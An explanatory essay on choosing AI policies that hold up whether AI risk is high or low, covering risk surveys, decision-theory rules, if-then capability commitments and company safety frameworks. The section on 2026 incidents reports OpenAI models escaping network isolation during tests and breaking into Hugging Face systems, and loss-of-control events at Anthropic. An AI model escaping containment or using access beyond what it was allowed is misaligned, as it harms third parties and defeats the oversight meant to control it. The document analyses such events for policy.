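# AI policies meant to hold up under both optimistic and pessimistic risk estimates

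## The dispute about AI risk and what a robust measure is

People who study and build artificial intelligence disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Their estimates of the probability range from near zero to near certainty, and nobody knows how to settle the question in advance. Meanwhile, governments have to decide whether to make AI companies publish their safety plans, whether to test new models before release, and whether to keep advanced chips out of China. Some people on both sides have therefore looked for policies that would be worth having whichever side is right.

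*Pessimists* think an AI catastrophe is likely enough to justify costly prevention now. *Optimists* think it is unlikely, or manageable with ordinary means. These terms describe views of the risk, not attitudes to technology, and some of the most worried people build AI systems for a living. A *robust measure* is a policy that does acceptably well compared with its alternatives, whichever side is right.

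Most of the proposals concern *frontier models*, the most capable general AI models of their time. Laws often define these as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Training produces a huge set of numbers, the *model weights*, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, especially in dangerous fields such as cyberattack or biology. It measures the model's ability but not its inclination, so a model that proves able to plan an attack may still never attempt one.

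### How far apart the estimates are

The best-known risk estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled authors at leading machine learning venues since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI leads to human extinction or to a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power; the mean was 18.3%. The 2023 median was 5%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. Only about a tenth of invited researchers replied, and staff of the frontier companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from.

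The same respondents split almost evenly on the pace of AI development. When asked which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. About half of these researchers put the risk at 10% or more, so a high estimate doesn't commit anyone to a particular policy.

Critics of the survey, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, object to how it frames the extinction question. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts answers doubts about the method by noting that four variants of the question gave similar medians in 2023. This addresses concerns about wording better than concerns about who chooses to answer. Self-selection can change the results a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which used a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey at a public event on AI risk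 at Harvard, found a median of around 50% before the event began.

Experts give lower estimates when the question is narrower. Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which tracks experts' predictions over time, asked its panel how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert's estimate depends on the speed of AI progress to 2030. The probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 is put at 2% if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical work.

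The panel thought smaller disasters were far more likely. Its median expert gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Someone who is optimistic about extinction can still expect an event of that size. All these figures depend heavily on how "catastrophe" is defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, counts a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. Its experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a better than 10% chance of reaching a catastrophic outcome within five years.

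Individual estimates cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99% and that of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, as effectively zero. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, also puts the ten-year figure above 10%, but he calls the risk from present models low (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*). Comparing these numbers can be misleading because many experts give no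 time frame, and "doom" can mean extinction or permanent loss of power (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025).

Some people decline to give a number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk, as Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60–80%, others called the risk low, and a third group said too little is known for an estimate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who are among the most prominent optimists, are close to that third group. In *At a glance*, they list a July 2024 essay titled "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy". If they are right, a policy that needs an agreed probability lacks a reliable basis, which is much of the reason that measures that don't need one are appealing.

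### What the two sides disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk from AI disagree more about causes and forecasts than about values. They used several language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026, and to break each argument into its premises: definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgements. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and looked for "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the others were resolved. On average, 40% of the roots concerned causal claims, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values.

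In their comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy, both men treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology. LeCun expects capability to arrive gradually, with countermeasures developing alongside it as they did for earlier technologies. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and eventually modify themselves, and he thinks an existential failure leaves no second chance. They disagree mostly about whether progress will be slow enough for safety work to keep pace, and whether people can recover from the failures along the way.

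Podcast guests are not a representative sample of the field, and speakers often leave their values unstated; Koçak and colleagues had to infer over 40% of the value premises. They are reassured by an earlier effort in which opposing experts talked for months and reached the same diagnosis. But I expect values to matter more once a policy requires sacrifices. Two people who both oppose extinction may still differ about how much growth, privacy or military advantage to give up for a one-in-fifty chance of preventing it.

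Field's survey of 111 AI experts found the same divide, with answers falling into two clusters. Respondents in one see AI as a controllable tool. They expect future systems to have no goals of their own and believe people can switch them off if they misbehave. Respondents in the other see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation. The least concerned respondents also knew the least about concepts from safety research. Field interprets this as a gap in knowledge that better communication could close. But concern could just as easily lead to knowledge, since people who worry about a subject read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single fellowship programme.

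Two other results from that survey matter more for policy. While 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth held both views. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

### Kinds of optimist

Optimists reach their conclusion by different routes, and the route decides which measures they can live with.

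In an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" that, like electricity, will be transformative, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building applications and adopting them, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity until they had redesigned whole factories around it, which took about forty years. Because Narayanan and Kapoor think benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, their argument holds even if laboratory progress is very fast. They want policy to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, and they warn that drastic interventions would make things much worse if AI does turn out to be normal. Disclosure and testing fit this view well, but requiring a licence to train models does not.

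*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at cautious institutions such as hospitals. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. More importantly, the group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, inside companies that face few barriers to using their own models. Slow adoption everywhere else would offer little protection if that happens.

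Other optimists expect very capable systems but think *alignment*, making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, is a tractable engineering problem. LeCun supports this view by pointing to gradual development and countermeasures. Another argument for it, common among the optimists whom Koçak and colleagues analysed, is that a designed machine will lack the drives that evolution gave animals. Optimists of this kind have good reason to fund safety research and testing, because their forecast depends on somebody doing that work, but much less reason to accept a halt to AI development.

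Industry accelerationists worry mainly about the harm done by delay. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, an essay in Persuasion, makes a moderate version of their argument: AI might help design a virus, but it might also help design a universal vaccine, and holding the technology back to avoid the virus could mean losing the vaccine. The essay still supports independent testing and government-mandated standards. A more committed accelerationist would resist both wherever they delay a release, and would more readily accept public research funding because it doesn't delay releases.

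Security hawks fear China more than they fear AI. They tend to side with pessimists on chip export controls and on protecting model weights from theft, but oppose them on anything that slows American companies. A hawk can oppose slowing down without thinking the risk is low, as long as they think losing the race would be worse. In a September 2026 poll for Politico, which Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) summarises, nearly half of Donald Trump's voters said the United States should not give up its lead even if keeping it meant taking risks. Yet 44% of his voters supported a pause in developing more powerful models, while 40% wanted to continue.

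### Compromise, agreement and robustness

People mix up three ideas when they talk about "common ground". The first is a compromise halfway between two positions. Suppose pessimists want to stop the training of larger models until someone can show how to control them, accelerationists want no limit, and a legislature orders a six-month delay. The delay probably solves nothing if the pessimists are right, and it loses the country six months if the accelerationists are right, so it may be a poor policy either way. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) devote part of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to why a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* is hard to find.

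People can also accept the same measure for different reasons. Hawks want strong security around model weights to keep them from China, while pessimists want it because a thief could run the model without safeguards. Their agreement makes a law easier to pass, but it is not evidence that the security would stop a determined intelligence service, and it may end once they disagree about who should pay.

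Whether a measure works under both optimistic and pessimistic estimates depends on its consequences. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a plausible candidate. If AI adds little to the danger, screening can still catch a person who orders parts of a pathogen without any help from AI. If AI adds a lot, screening obstructs one route to disaster. Testing can show whether actual screening does either. Robustness is also a matter of degree. A *no-regret* measure is at least as good as doing nothing whichever side is right, while a *low-regret* one is slightly worse than doing nothing if the optimists are right.

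Any measure should be judged by who accepts it and whether it works if the other side is right. The second test is uncomfortable for both sides. Pessimists have to explain what drawbacks and benefits their proposal would have if AI spread as slowly as electricity did, and optimists have to explain what theirs would accomplish if AI systems began improving themselves in three years. Liability law, for instance, can make a company more careful if it expects to be sued after an accident, but it does little to prevent a disaster after which no courts would remain.

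### The incidents of 2026

The dispute gained real cases in the summer of 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic also had loss-of-control incidents. Pessimists had seemed to be losing the public argument for most of two years, according to a Bloomberg article that appears in Greek as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, and these events brought their fears into the mainstream. They also made it much harder to argue that the risk of AI agents overstepping their authority is purely theoretical. People still disagree about what the incidents show. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, observe that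 safety researchers largely saw a crisis for alignment, and look for a position between those researchers and the cybersecurity community. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, treats the matter as a familiar kind of industrial accident. Scientific American reported that the disclosed damage was limited, which fits LeCun's expectation that people can recover from failures and learn from them. But the model chiefly responsible was one OpenAI had not released, which counts against the claim that the risks come mainly from deployment. Hugging Face had also gone to the FBI before it knew whose agents had broken in.

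## What decision theory says when the probability is disputed

Decision theory has several rules for choosing a policy, some of which work without a probability. An invented example shows how different the resulting choices can be even when everyone accepts the same facts.

Suppose we will live in either a mild world, where ordinary institutions can cope with AI, or a severe world, where AI causes a catastrophe unless somebody prevents it. A government can impose no rule, make AI companies disclose their safety plans and test results, or require a licence to train a frontier model. The table gives the loss from each policy on a scale where 100 is the damage from a catastrophe that nobody tried to prevent. Losses include the cost of the policy, so licensing has a loss of 20 even in the mild world. The numbers are made up.

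| Policy | Loss in mild world | Loss in severe world | Expected loss if severe world has 1% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 100 | 1 | 10 | 50 | 80 |
| Disclosure | 1 | 70 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 35.5 | 50 |
| Licensing | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A policy's *expected loss* is the average of its two losses, weighted by the probability of each world. Choosing the lowest expected loss maximises *expected value*, the standard rule in economics. If p is the probability of the severe world, the expected loss is 100p with no rule, 1 + 69p with disclosure and 20 with licensing. Disclosure therefore beats no rule when p is above 1/31, or 3.2%, and licensing beats disclosure when p is above 19/69, or 27.5%.

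Two legislators who assign the severe world probabilities of 10% and 50% would both vote for disclosure over nothing, but they wouldn't both consider disclosure enough. The one at 50% expects to lose 35.5 under disclosure and only 20 under licensing, so that legislator would think it a serious mistake to stop at disclosure.

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every possible world and better in at least one. Optimists and pessimists can then agree on which of the two is better without agreeing on the probability, but dominance is rare. No policy in the table dominates any other.

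*Regret* is the gap between a policy's loss and the loss from the best available policy in the same world. *Minimax regret* means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In the severe world, the loss is 100 with no rule and 20 with licensing, so the regret of having no rule is 80. Licensing has its largest regret, 20, in the mild world, where the loss is 20 with licensing and zero with no rule. Minimax regret therefore picks licensing even if the severe world has one chance in a million, a result most optimists would find absurd.

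Regret here is a stricter measure than in the terms "no-regret" and "low-regret", which compare a policy only with doing nothing. Disclosure is low-regret because it scores only one point lower than doing nothing if the optimists are right, but its regret in the severe world is still 50.

*Robust satisficing* means looking for a policy that is good enough in as many plausible worlds as possible. Which policies qualify depends on the largest loss people will accept. If the limit is 75, disclosure and licensing both pass in both worlds, but at 50 only licensing does. At 10, licensing fails in both worlds, while disclosure and having no rule pass in the mild one.

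### The value of evidence

Suppose the government could run a perfect test that reveals which world is real in time to act. The test adds 1 to its losses, and the government then chooses no rule in the mild world and licensing in the severe one. Its total loss is 1 in the mild world and 21 in the severe one, for an expected loss of 1 + 20p. Testing beats no rule if the severe world has more than a 1.25% chance, and beats licensing if that chance is less than 95%. It also dominates disclosure, which has the same loss in the mild world and a far larger one in the severe world. The largest regret from testing is 1, so testing is also the minimax-regret choice.

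Both camps therefore have good reason to want evidence, unless they are already almost certain. Narayanan and Kapoor think people know remarkably little about how attackers actually use AI. To reduce uncertainty, they want more research on this and more joint studies by researchers with opposing views. They would also judge a policy partly by whether it makes evidence easier or harder to gather. Open models, for example, make outside research easier, while closed models may make it easier to monitor how people use them.

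Evidence quickly loses value if it comes late. If half of the preventable damage happens before the result arrives, the loss in the severe world rises from 21 to 61, and testing beats licensing only when p is below 31.7%. If all the damage happens first, the losses are 1 and 101, and the government would have done better in either world by not spending the money. The gradual progress LeCun describes would leave time to learn from tests, but the failure Yampolskiy describes, with no second chance, might not. Real tests also sometimes give wrong results, which is a problem for any rule that depends on them.

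### Robust Decision Making

Real policy decisions require considering more than two possible futures. Lempert, Popper and Bankes at RAND, an American policy research institute, are the best-known advocates of *Robust Decision Making*, a method for comparing policies across thousands of possible futures. They designed it for *deep uncertainty*, where people can list what might happen but can't say how likely each possibility is. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) says the method is meant to improve decisions rather than predictions.

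Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, explain the method through a study that Robalino and Lempert published in 2000. Robalino and Lempert wanted to know when governments should add subsidies for energy-efficient technology to a carbon tax. They went through these steps:

1. They built a computer model of an economy in which many different people and firms decide how much energy to use, and each round of decisions affects the next.
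2. They listed three policies: a tax, a subsidy, and both together.
3. They set a plausible range for each uncertain quantity. They could fix some quantities, such as the carbon concentration before industrialisation (280 parts per million), but the strength of the link between energy costs and economic growth could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.1. Since the possible combinations were too many to run, they used a search algorithm to select 1,611 of them.
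4. They varied the five quantities that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret in every future.
5. They looked for the conditions in which each policy did badly. The tax alone could fall behind the combined policy if people had varied preferences and either learned about new technologies by adopting them or made them cheaper by adopting them in large numbers.
6. The last step is to search the full range of futures for counterexamples, revise the policies or the ranges, and run the analysis again.

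Robalino and Lempert brought probabilities back in at the end by mapping which policy was better for each combination of two probabilities, that of severe climate damage and that of an economy with those learning and scale effects. The combined policy did better when both were moderate or large. People using such a map need to agree only on which side of a dividing line the probabilities fall, not on their exact values. Lempert also wants the people who disagree to take part in the analysis. In his *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), he hopes this could repair broken conversations between experts, officials and the public.

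The method has been slow to reach AI policy. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a 2026 project proposal, says its author knew of nobody applying it to AI governance. It proposes a model that generates tens of thousands of futures, on which policy institutes could test their plans. The institutes would also choose "signposts", observable events that would trigger a switch to a plan prepared in advance. The proposal admits that if governments keep the relevant facts secret, a signpost may appear only when it is already time to react. Institutes that share one model may also share its mistakes. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series of articles, introduces AI governance researchers to the same family of tools.

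RAND's own work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most mental work, includes related exercises. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of a scenario in which participants played senior American security officials responding to an AI crisis. Such exercises can reveal how officials might react, but four runs of one scenario can't show where a policy fails across thousands of futures. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take an approach closer to the method in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, arguing that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and keep its later options open.

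### Problems with counting futures

Counting the futures in which a policy works well amounts to treating every future as equally likely, an objection that Mogensen and Thorstad make in general terms. Suppose an analyst describes one severe world and nine versions of the mild world that differ only in how fast hospitals and schools adopt AI. Having no rule then works well in nine of the ten futures. If the analyst instead describes one mild world and nine severe ones, having no rule works well in only one, although the risk is the same.

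Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the method might avoid the objection by counting reasonable probability estimates instead of futures. If no single estimate is correct, a count of them isn't a probability in the usual sense. But analysts who use the method more often count futures, exactly one of which will happen, and Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to avoid in that case.

Mogensen and Thorstad also criticise the use of regret to decide what is good enough, because regret depends on which other policies are under consideration. If the government in the invented example refuses to consider licensing, the largest regret from disclosure falls from 50 to 1. Disclosure then looks almost perfect, although it prevents no more damage than before. Lempert, Popper and Bankes defend regret by arguing that decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen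 and Thorstad prefer a fixed limit, especially for catastrophes. They point out that a runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

Even if both camps accept disclosure, it is robust under a fixed limit only if people can tolerate what would still happen in the severe world. Mogensen and Thorstad also note that Robust Decision Making is too new for anyone to know whether it improves results over the long run, so the case for it rests mostly on intuitions about good decisions.

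### Narayanan and Kapoor's case

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to stop basing policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers how a forecaster might justify such a number to a sceptic. Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, but there are no comparable past events from which to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. There is no comparable theory of technological progress or loss of control over AI.

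That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament that began in 2022 and lasted months, the middle half of AI experts still put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 anywhere from 0.25% to 12%. The median among expert forecasters was 0.38%. If extinction is the severe world in the invented example, the 3.2% threshold at which disclosure becomes worthwhile falls well inside the AI experts' range.

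A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't help much in judging their estimate of extinction risk, because scoring rules barely penalise exaggerating the probability of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who also knows them but never gives a figure below 1%. By their calculation, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let people check who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of near-term milestones can be useful, but skill at those is weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

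Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that expected-value reasoning lets someone who thinks extinction almost infinitely bad justify nearly any restriction. In the invented example, if an unregulated catastrophe causes a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, and licensing still limits the loss to 20, licensing has the lower expected loss at any probability above 0.2%. They also appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

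Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that compromising between the optimistic and pessimistic views doesn't solve the problem, because some policies reduce one danger and increase another. Keeping powerful models in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, but it would also concentrate the market and leave many products with the same weaknesses. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, have the opposite effects. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for research funding, where they think compromise is healthy.

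In place of compromise, they want policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Their main strategy is *resilience*, by which they mean preparing society to limit the damage from shocks. They sort its policies into four classes:

- Policies that strengthen society in general, such as protecting the free press and fair labour markets.
- Groundwork for later defences, such as transparency requirements, research on AI risks and technical expertise in government.
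- Protections that help whatever happens with AI, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers.
- Policies that help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control, such as promoting open models and having several competing regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor call every class but the last "no regret" and recommend pursuing the last cautiously for now. They reject *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through measures such as export controls, licences and bans on open models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that enforcement would have to become harsher as training gets cheaper. Chip export controls therefore fail their test, although pessimists and security hawks often both support them.

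"No regret" somewhat overstates the case. Disclosure takes some staff time even if the risk is negligible. Open models are a bigger problem for the argument, since Narayanan and Kapoor admit that promoting them could do harm if superintelligence is possible. Recommending them now makes sense only if that danger is unlikely or distant, which is a judgement about probability even without a number. A reader of the 2024 essay noticed a similar gap and asked whether policies that should help even when the risk is negligible should also help when it is high.

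### The AI Futures Project's replies

Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophic failure of alignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. They contrast it with nuclear war, whose probability mainly reflects how unpredictable events are. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters have to rely on judgement for nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more.

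The group also compares "speculative risk" to an argument about COVID-19 from early March 2020, when some people thought a pandemic was too uncertain to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread outside China. The group concludes that people who are very unsure about a danger shouldn't act as though they were certain of safety.

That principle is sound, but it doesn't refute much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The group concedes that the two never explicitly tell governments to ignore speculative risks, and Narayanan and Kapoor's list includes early warning systems and research on risks. One vindicated worry is also too little evidence to judge how often such worries come true, and the group itself mentions one that didn't, the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet.

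Its objection about consistency is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor want action against the erosion of social trust, though nobody has a precise model or reliable probability for that either. If a government can act on plausible reasoning about social trust, it needs a further argument for not doing the same about misalignment.

The two sides are closer on policy. The AI Futures Project supports transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and international cooperation, and describes Narayanan and Kapoor as maybe "75% allies". They disagree when reducing one risk increases another. The group wants governments to make those tradeoffs knowing that AI may be the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced. It also doubts that spreading powerful AI widely would help governments respond to shocks. It argues that a state that suddenly needs to cut off money to terrorists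 can do so more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

### Disputed losses

No decision rule can settle that disagreement, because it is about the losses as well as the probability. In the invented table, licensing limits the loss in the severe world to 20. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject that figure, since they think nonproliferation makes AI risks worse in the long run. If licensing leaves a loss of 75 there, disclosure dominates licensing, and the probability no longer matters to the choice between them. A pessimist might say that publishing safety plans would do almost nothing to stop a system that its makers can't control. If disclosure only reduces the loss from 100 to 99, it is better than having no rule only when the severe world is more likely than not.

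When such a dispute is about values, analysts can repeat their comparisons with different ways of valuing outcomes, as Lempert, Popper and Bankes recommend. That would at least show whether the case for a policy depends on one side's values.

A decision table can also leave out important options or consequences. Nordström (2021) argues in *AI under great uncertainty* that governments deciding whether to use AI in public decision-making may not know all their options or what would follow from them. The same is true of catastrophic risk, where the best policy may be one that nobody has proposed. Some losses are much easier to investigate. For example, people who disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe can still measure how many dangerous DNA orders a screening system misses.

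## Rules that take effect when a model reaches a set capability

A *conditional rule*, or if-then commitment, is a duty that takes effect only when a model reaches a stated capability. Such rules try to do what the government did in the invented example, but with real tests instead of a perfect one. AI companies have written most of the existing rules in *safety frameworks*, which are published documents on how a developer measures severe risks and what it will do about them.

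### The parts of a conditional rule

A conditional rule needs a capability threshold, a test for it, a safeguard, and someone to check that the company complies. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

His threshold is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He imagines this person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses the threshold if it would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%.

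Once a model reaches the set capability, the company may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the dangerous advice it can now give. The company must also store the model's weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A company that can't do both must not deploy the model or even keep it, which probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

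Testing whether a model has reached the threshold is harder. Ideally, researchers would give such people the model and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody can allow that. Researchers can come closer by having volunteers do similar laboratory work with a harmless organism, or by having a human expert play the part of a future model and advise novices by chat. When Karnofsky wrote, though, most tests consisted of questions about chemistry and biology. A model that answers these badly is unlikely to be much use as a weapons adviser, but one that answers them well may still be no help with laboratory work.

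Companies at first checked their own compliance, with some involvement from their boards. Karnofsky expected outside audits to follow, and thought regulators might be able to turn the rules that had proved practical into law within about two years.

### Why both sides might accept one

People can accept such a rule without agreeing on when the capability will arrive, or whether it ever will. If it arrives next year, pessimists get strong safeguards then, which the company promised before it had a finished product to protect. If it never arrives, Karnofsky suggests, optimists have agreed to little more than paying for tests.

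This holds only if the tests rarely raise false alarms and the threshold marks a real danger. A conditional rule also suits some optimists better than others. It gives companies a reason to develop the countermeasures LeCun is counting on. Narayanan and Kapoor would have more trouble with it because they reject bans on open models, and crossing the threshold might rule out open release, since anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Karnofsky thinks open models have very large benefits and leaves unsettled whether a model past the threshold could be released openly.

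He also says that conditional rules suit sudden, preventable disasters but are poorly suited to harm that builds up through many small incidents. The erosion of social trust that worries Narayanan and Kapoor would never cross such a threshold.

### What an imperfect test does to the losses

Suppose the test in the invented example now misses 30% of severe cases and raises a false alarm in 10% of mild ones. An alarm leads to licensing, which has a loss of 20, and without an alarm there is no rule.

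- In the mild world, the loss is 1 for the test plus 10% of 20, a total of 3.
- In the severe world, the loss is 1 for the test plus 70% of 20 plus 30% of 100, a total of 45.

If p is again the probability of the severe world, the conditional rule has an expected loss of 3 + 42p. It beats having no rule when p is above 3/58, or 5.2%, and beats licensing when p is below 17/42, or 40.5%. It no longer dominates disclosure, which has a loss of only 1 in the mild world and is better than the conditional rule when p is below 7.4%.

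The legislator who gives the severe world a 10% chance would still vote for the conditional rule, but the one who gives it a 50% chance would now prefer to license everybody.

| Test | Severe cases missed | False alarms | Loss in mild world | Loss in severe world | Beats both no rule and licensing when p is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 1 | 21 | 1.25% and 95% |
| Imperfect | 30% | 10% | 3 | 45 | 5.2% and 40.5% |
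| Fewer misses | 10% | 10% | 3 | 29 | 4.1% and 65.4% |
| No false alarms | 30% | 0% | 1 | 45 | 1.8% and 43.2% |
| Earlier trigger | 10% | 30% | 7 | 29 | 9.0% and 59.1% |

Optimists and pessimists should care about different errors. Getting rid of false alarms makes the rule acceptable to people who put the risk at 2%, and reducing misses makes it acceptable to people who put the risk at 50%. Each change does little for the other group.

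Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that safeguards apply when tests suggest a model is getting close to the threshold. With the same test, an earlier trigger catches more of the dangerous models but also stops more of the harmless ones. In the last row of the table, the earlier trigger gains the support of the legislator whose risk estimate is 50% but loses the support of the one at 10%, who would go back to favoring disclosure. Keeping the support of both would require a better test.

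Nobody knows the error rates of tests for dangerous models. To measure how often a test misses such models, researchers would need a set they already knew to be dangerous.

### From the Seoul commitments to Anthropic's rewrite

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of company safety frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of them. Many followed from the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks before a summit in France the next year. Each company would set thresholds at which risks became intolerable and, in the extreme case, would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. The commitments left the companies to choose these thresholds later.

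Anthropic's first framework, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

The written trigger had some effect in May 2025, when Anthropic first applied its third level of safeguards. These included classifiers, which are separate programs that block requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. When Anthropic (2026) explained its later changes to the policy, it said that it had needed to develop the classifiers to comply with its own rule, and that the cost was reasonable.

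In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It hadn't reached the higher levels, so no test result forced the change. Anthropic said that the capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. It cited RAND's judgement that security good enough to stop the most capable intelligence services is "currently not possible".

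Biological risk proved hard to assess, as Karnofsky's account of quick tests would suggest. Anthropic's models could now pass most of these tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

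The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. The policy does not commit Anthropic to stopping if several companies are close together and one is careless, which a pessimist would consider the most dangerous case.

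Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments. In its log of later changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, which is a freedom any company has without such a policy.

### OpenAI's Critical designation

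A written trigger was more likely to work for cyberattacks, because a test on real software can show fairly quickly whether an attack succeeds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

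On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model could act as an agent.

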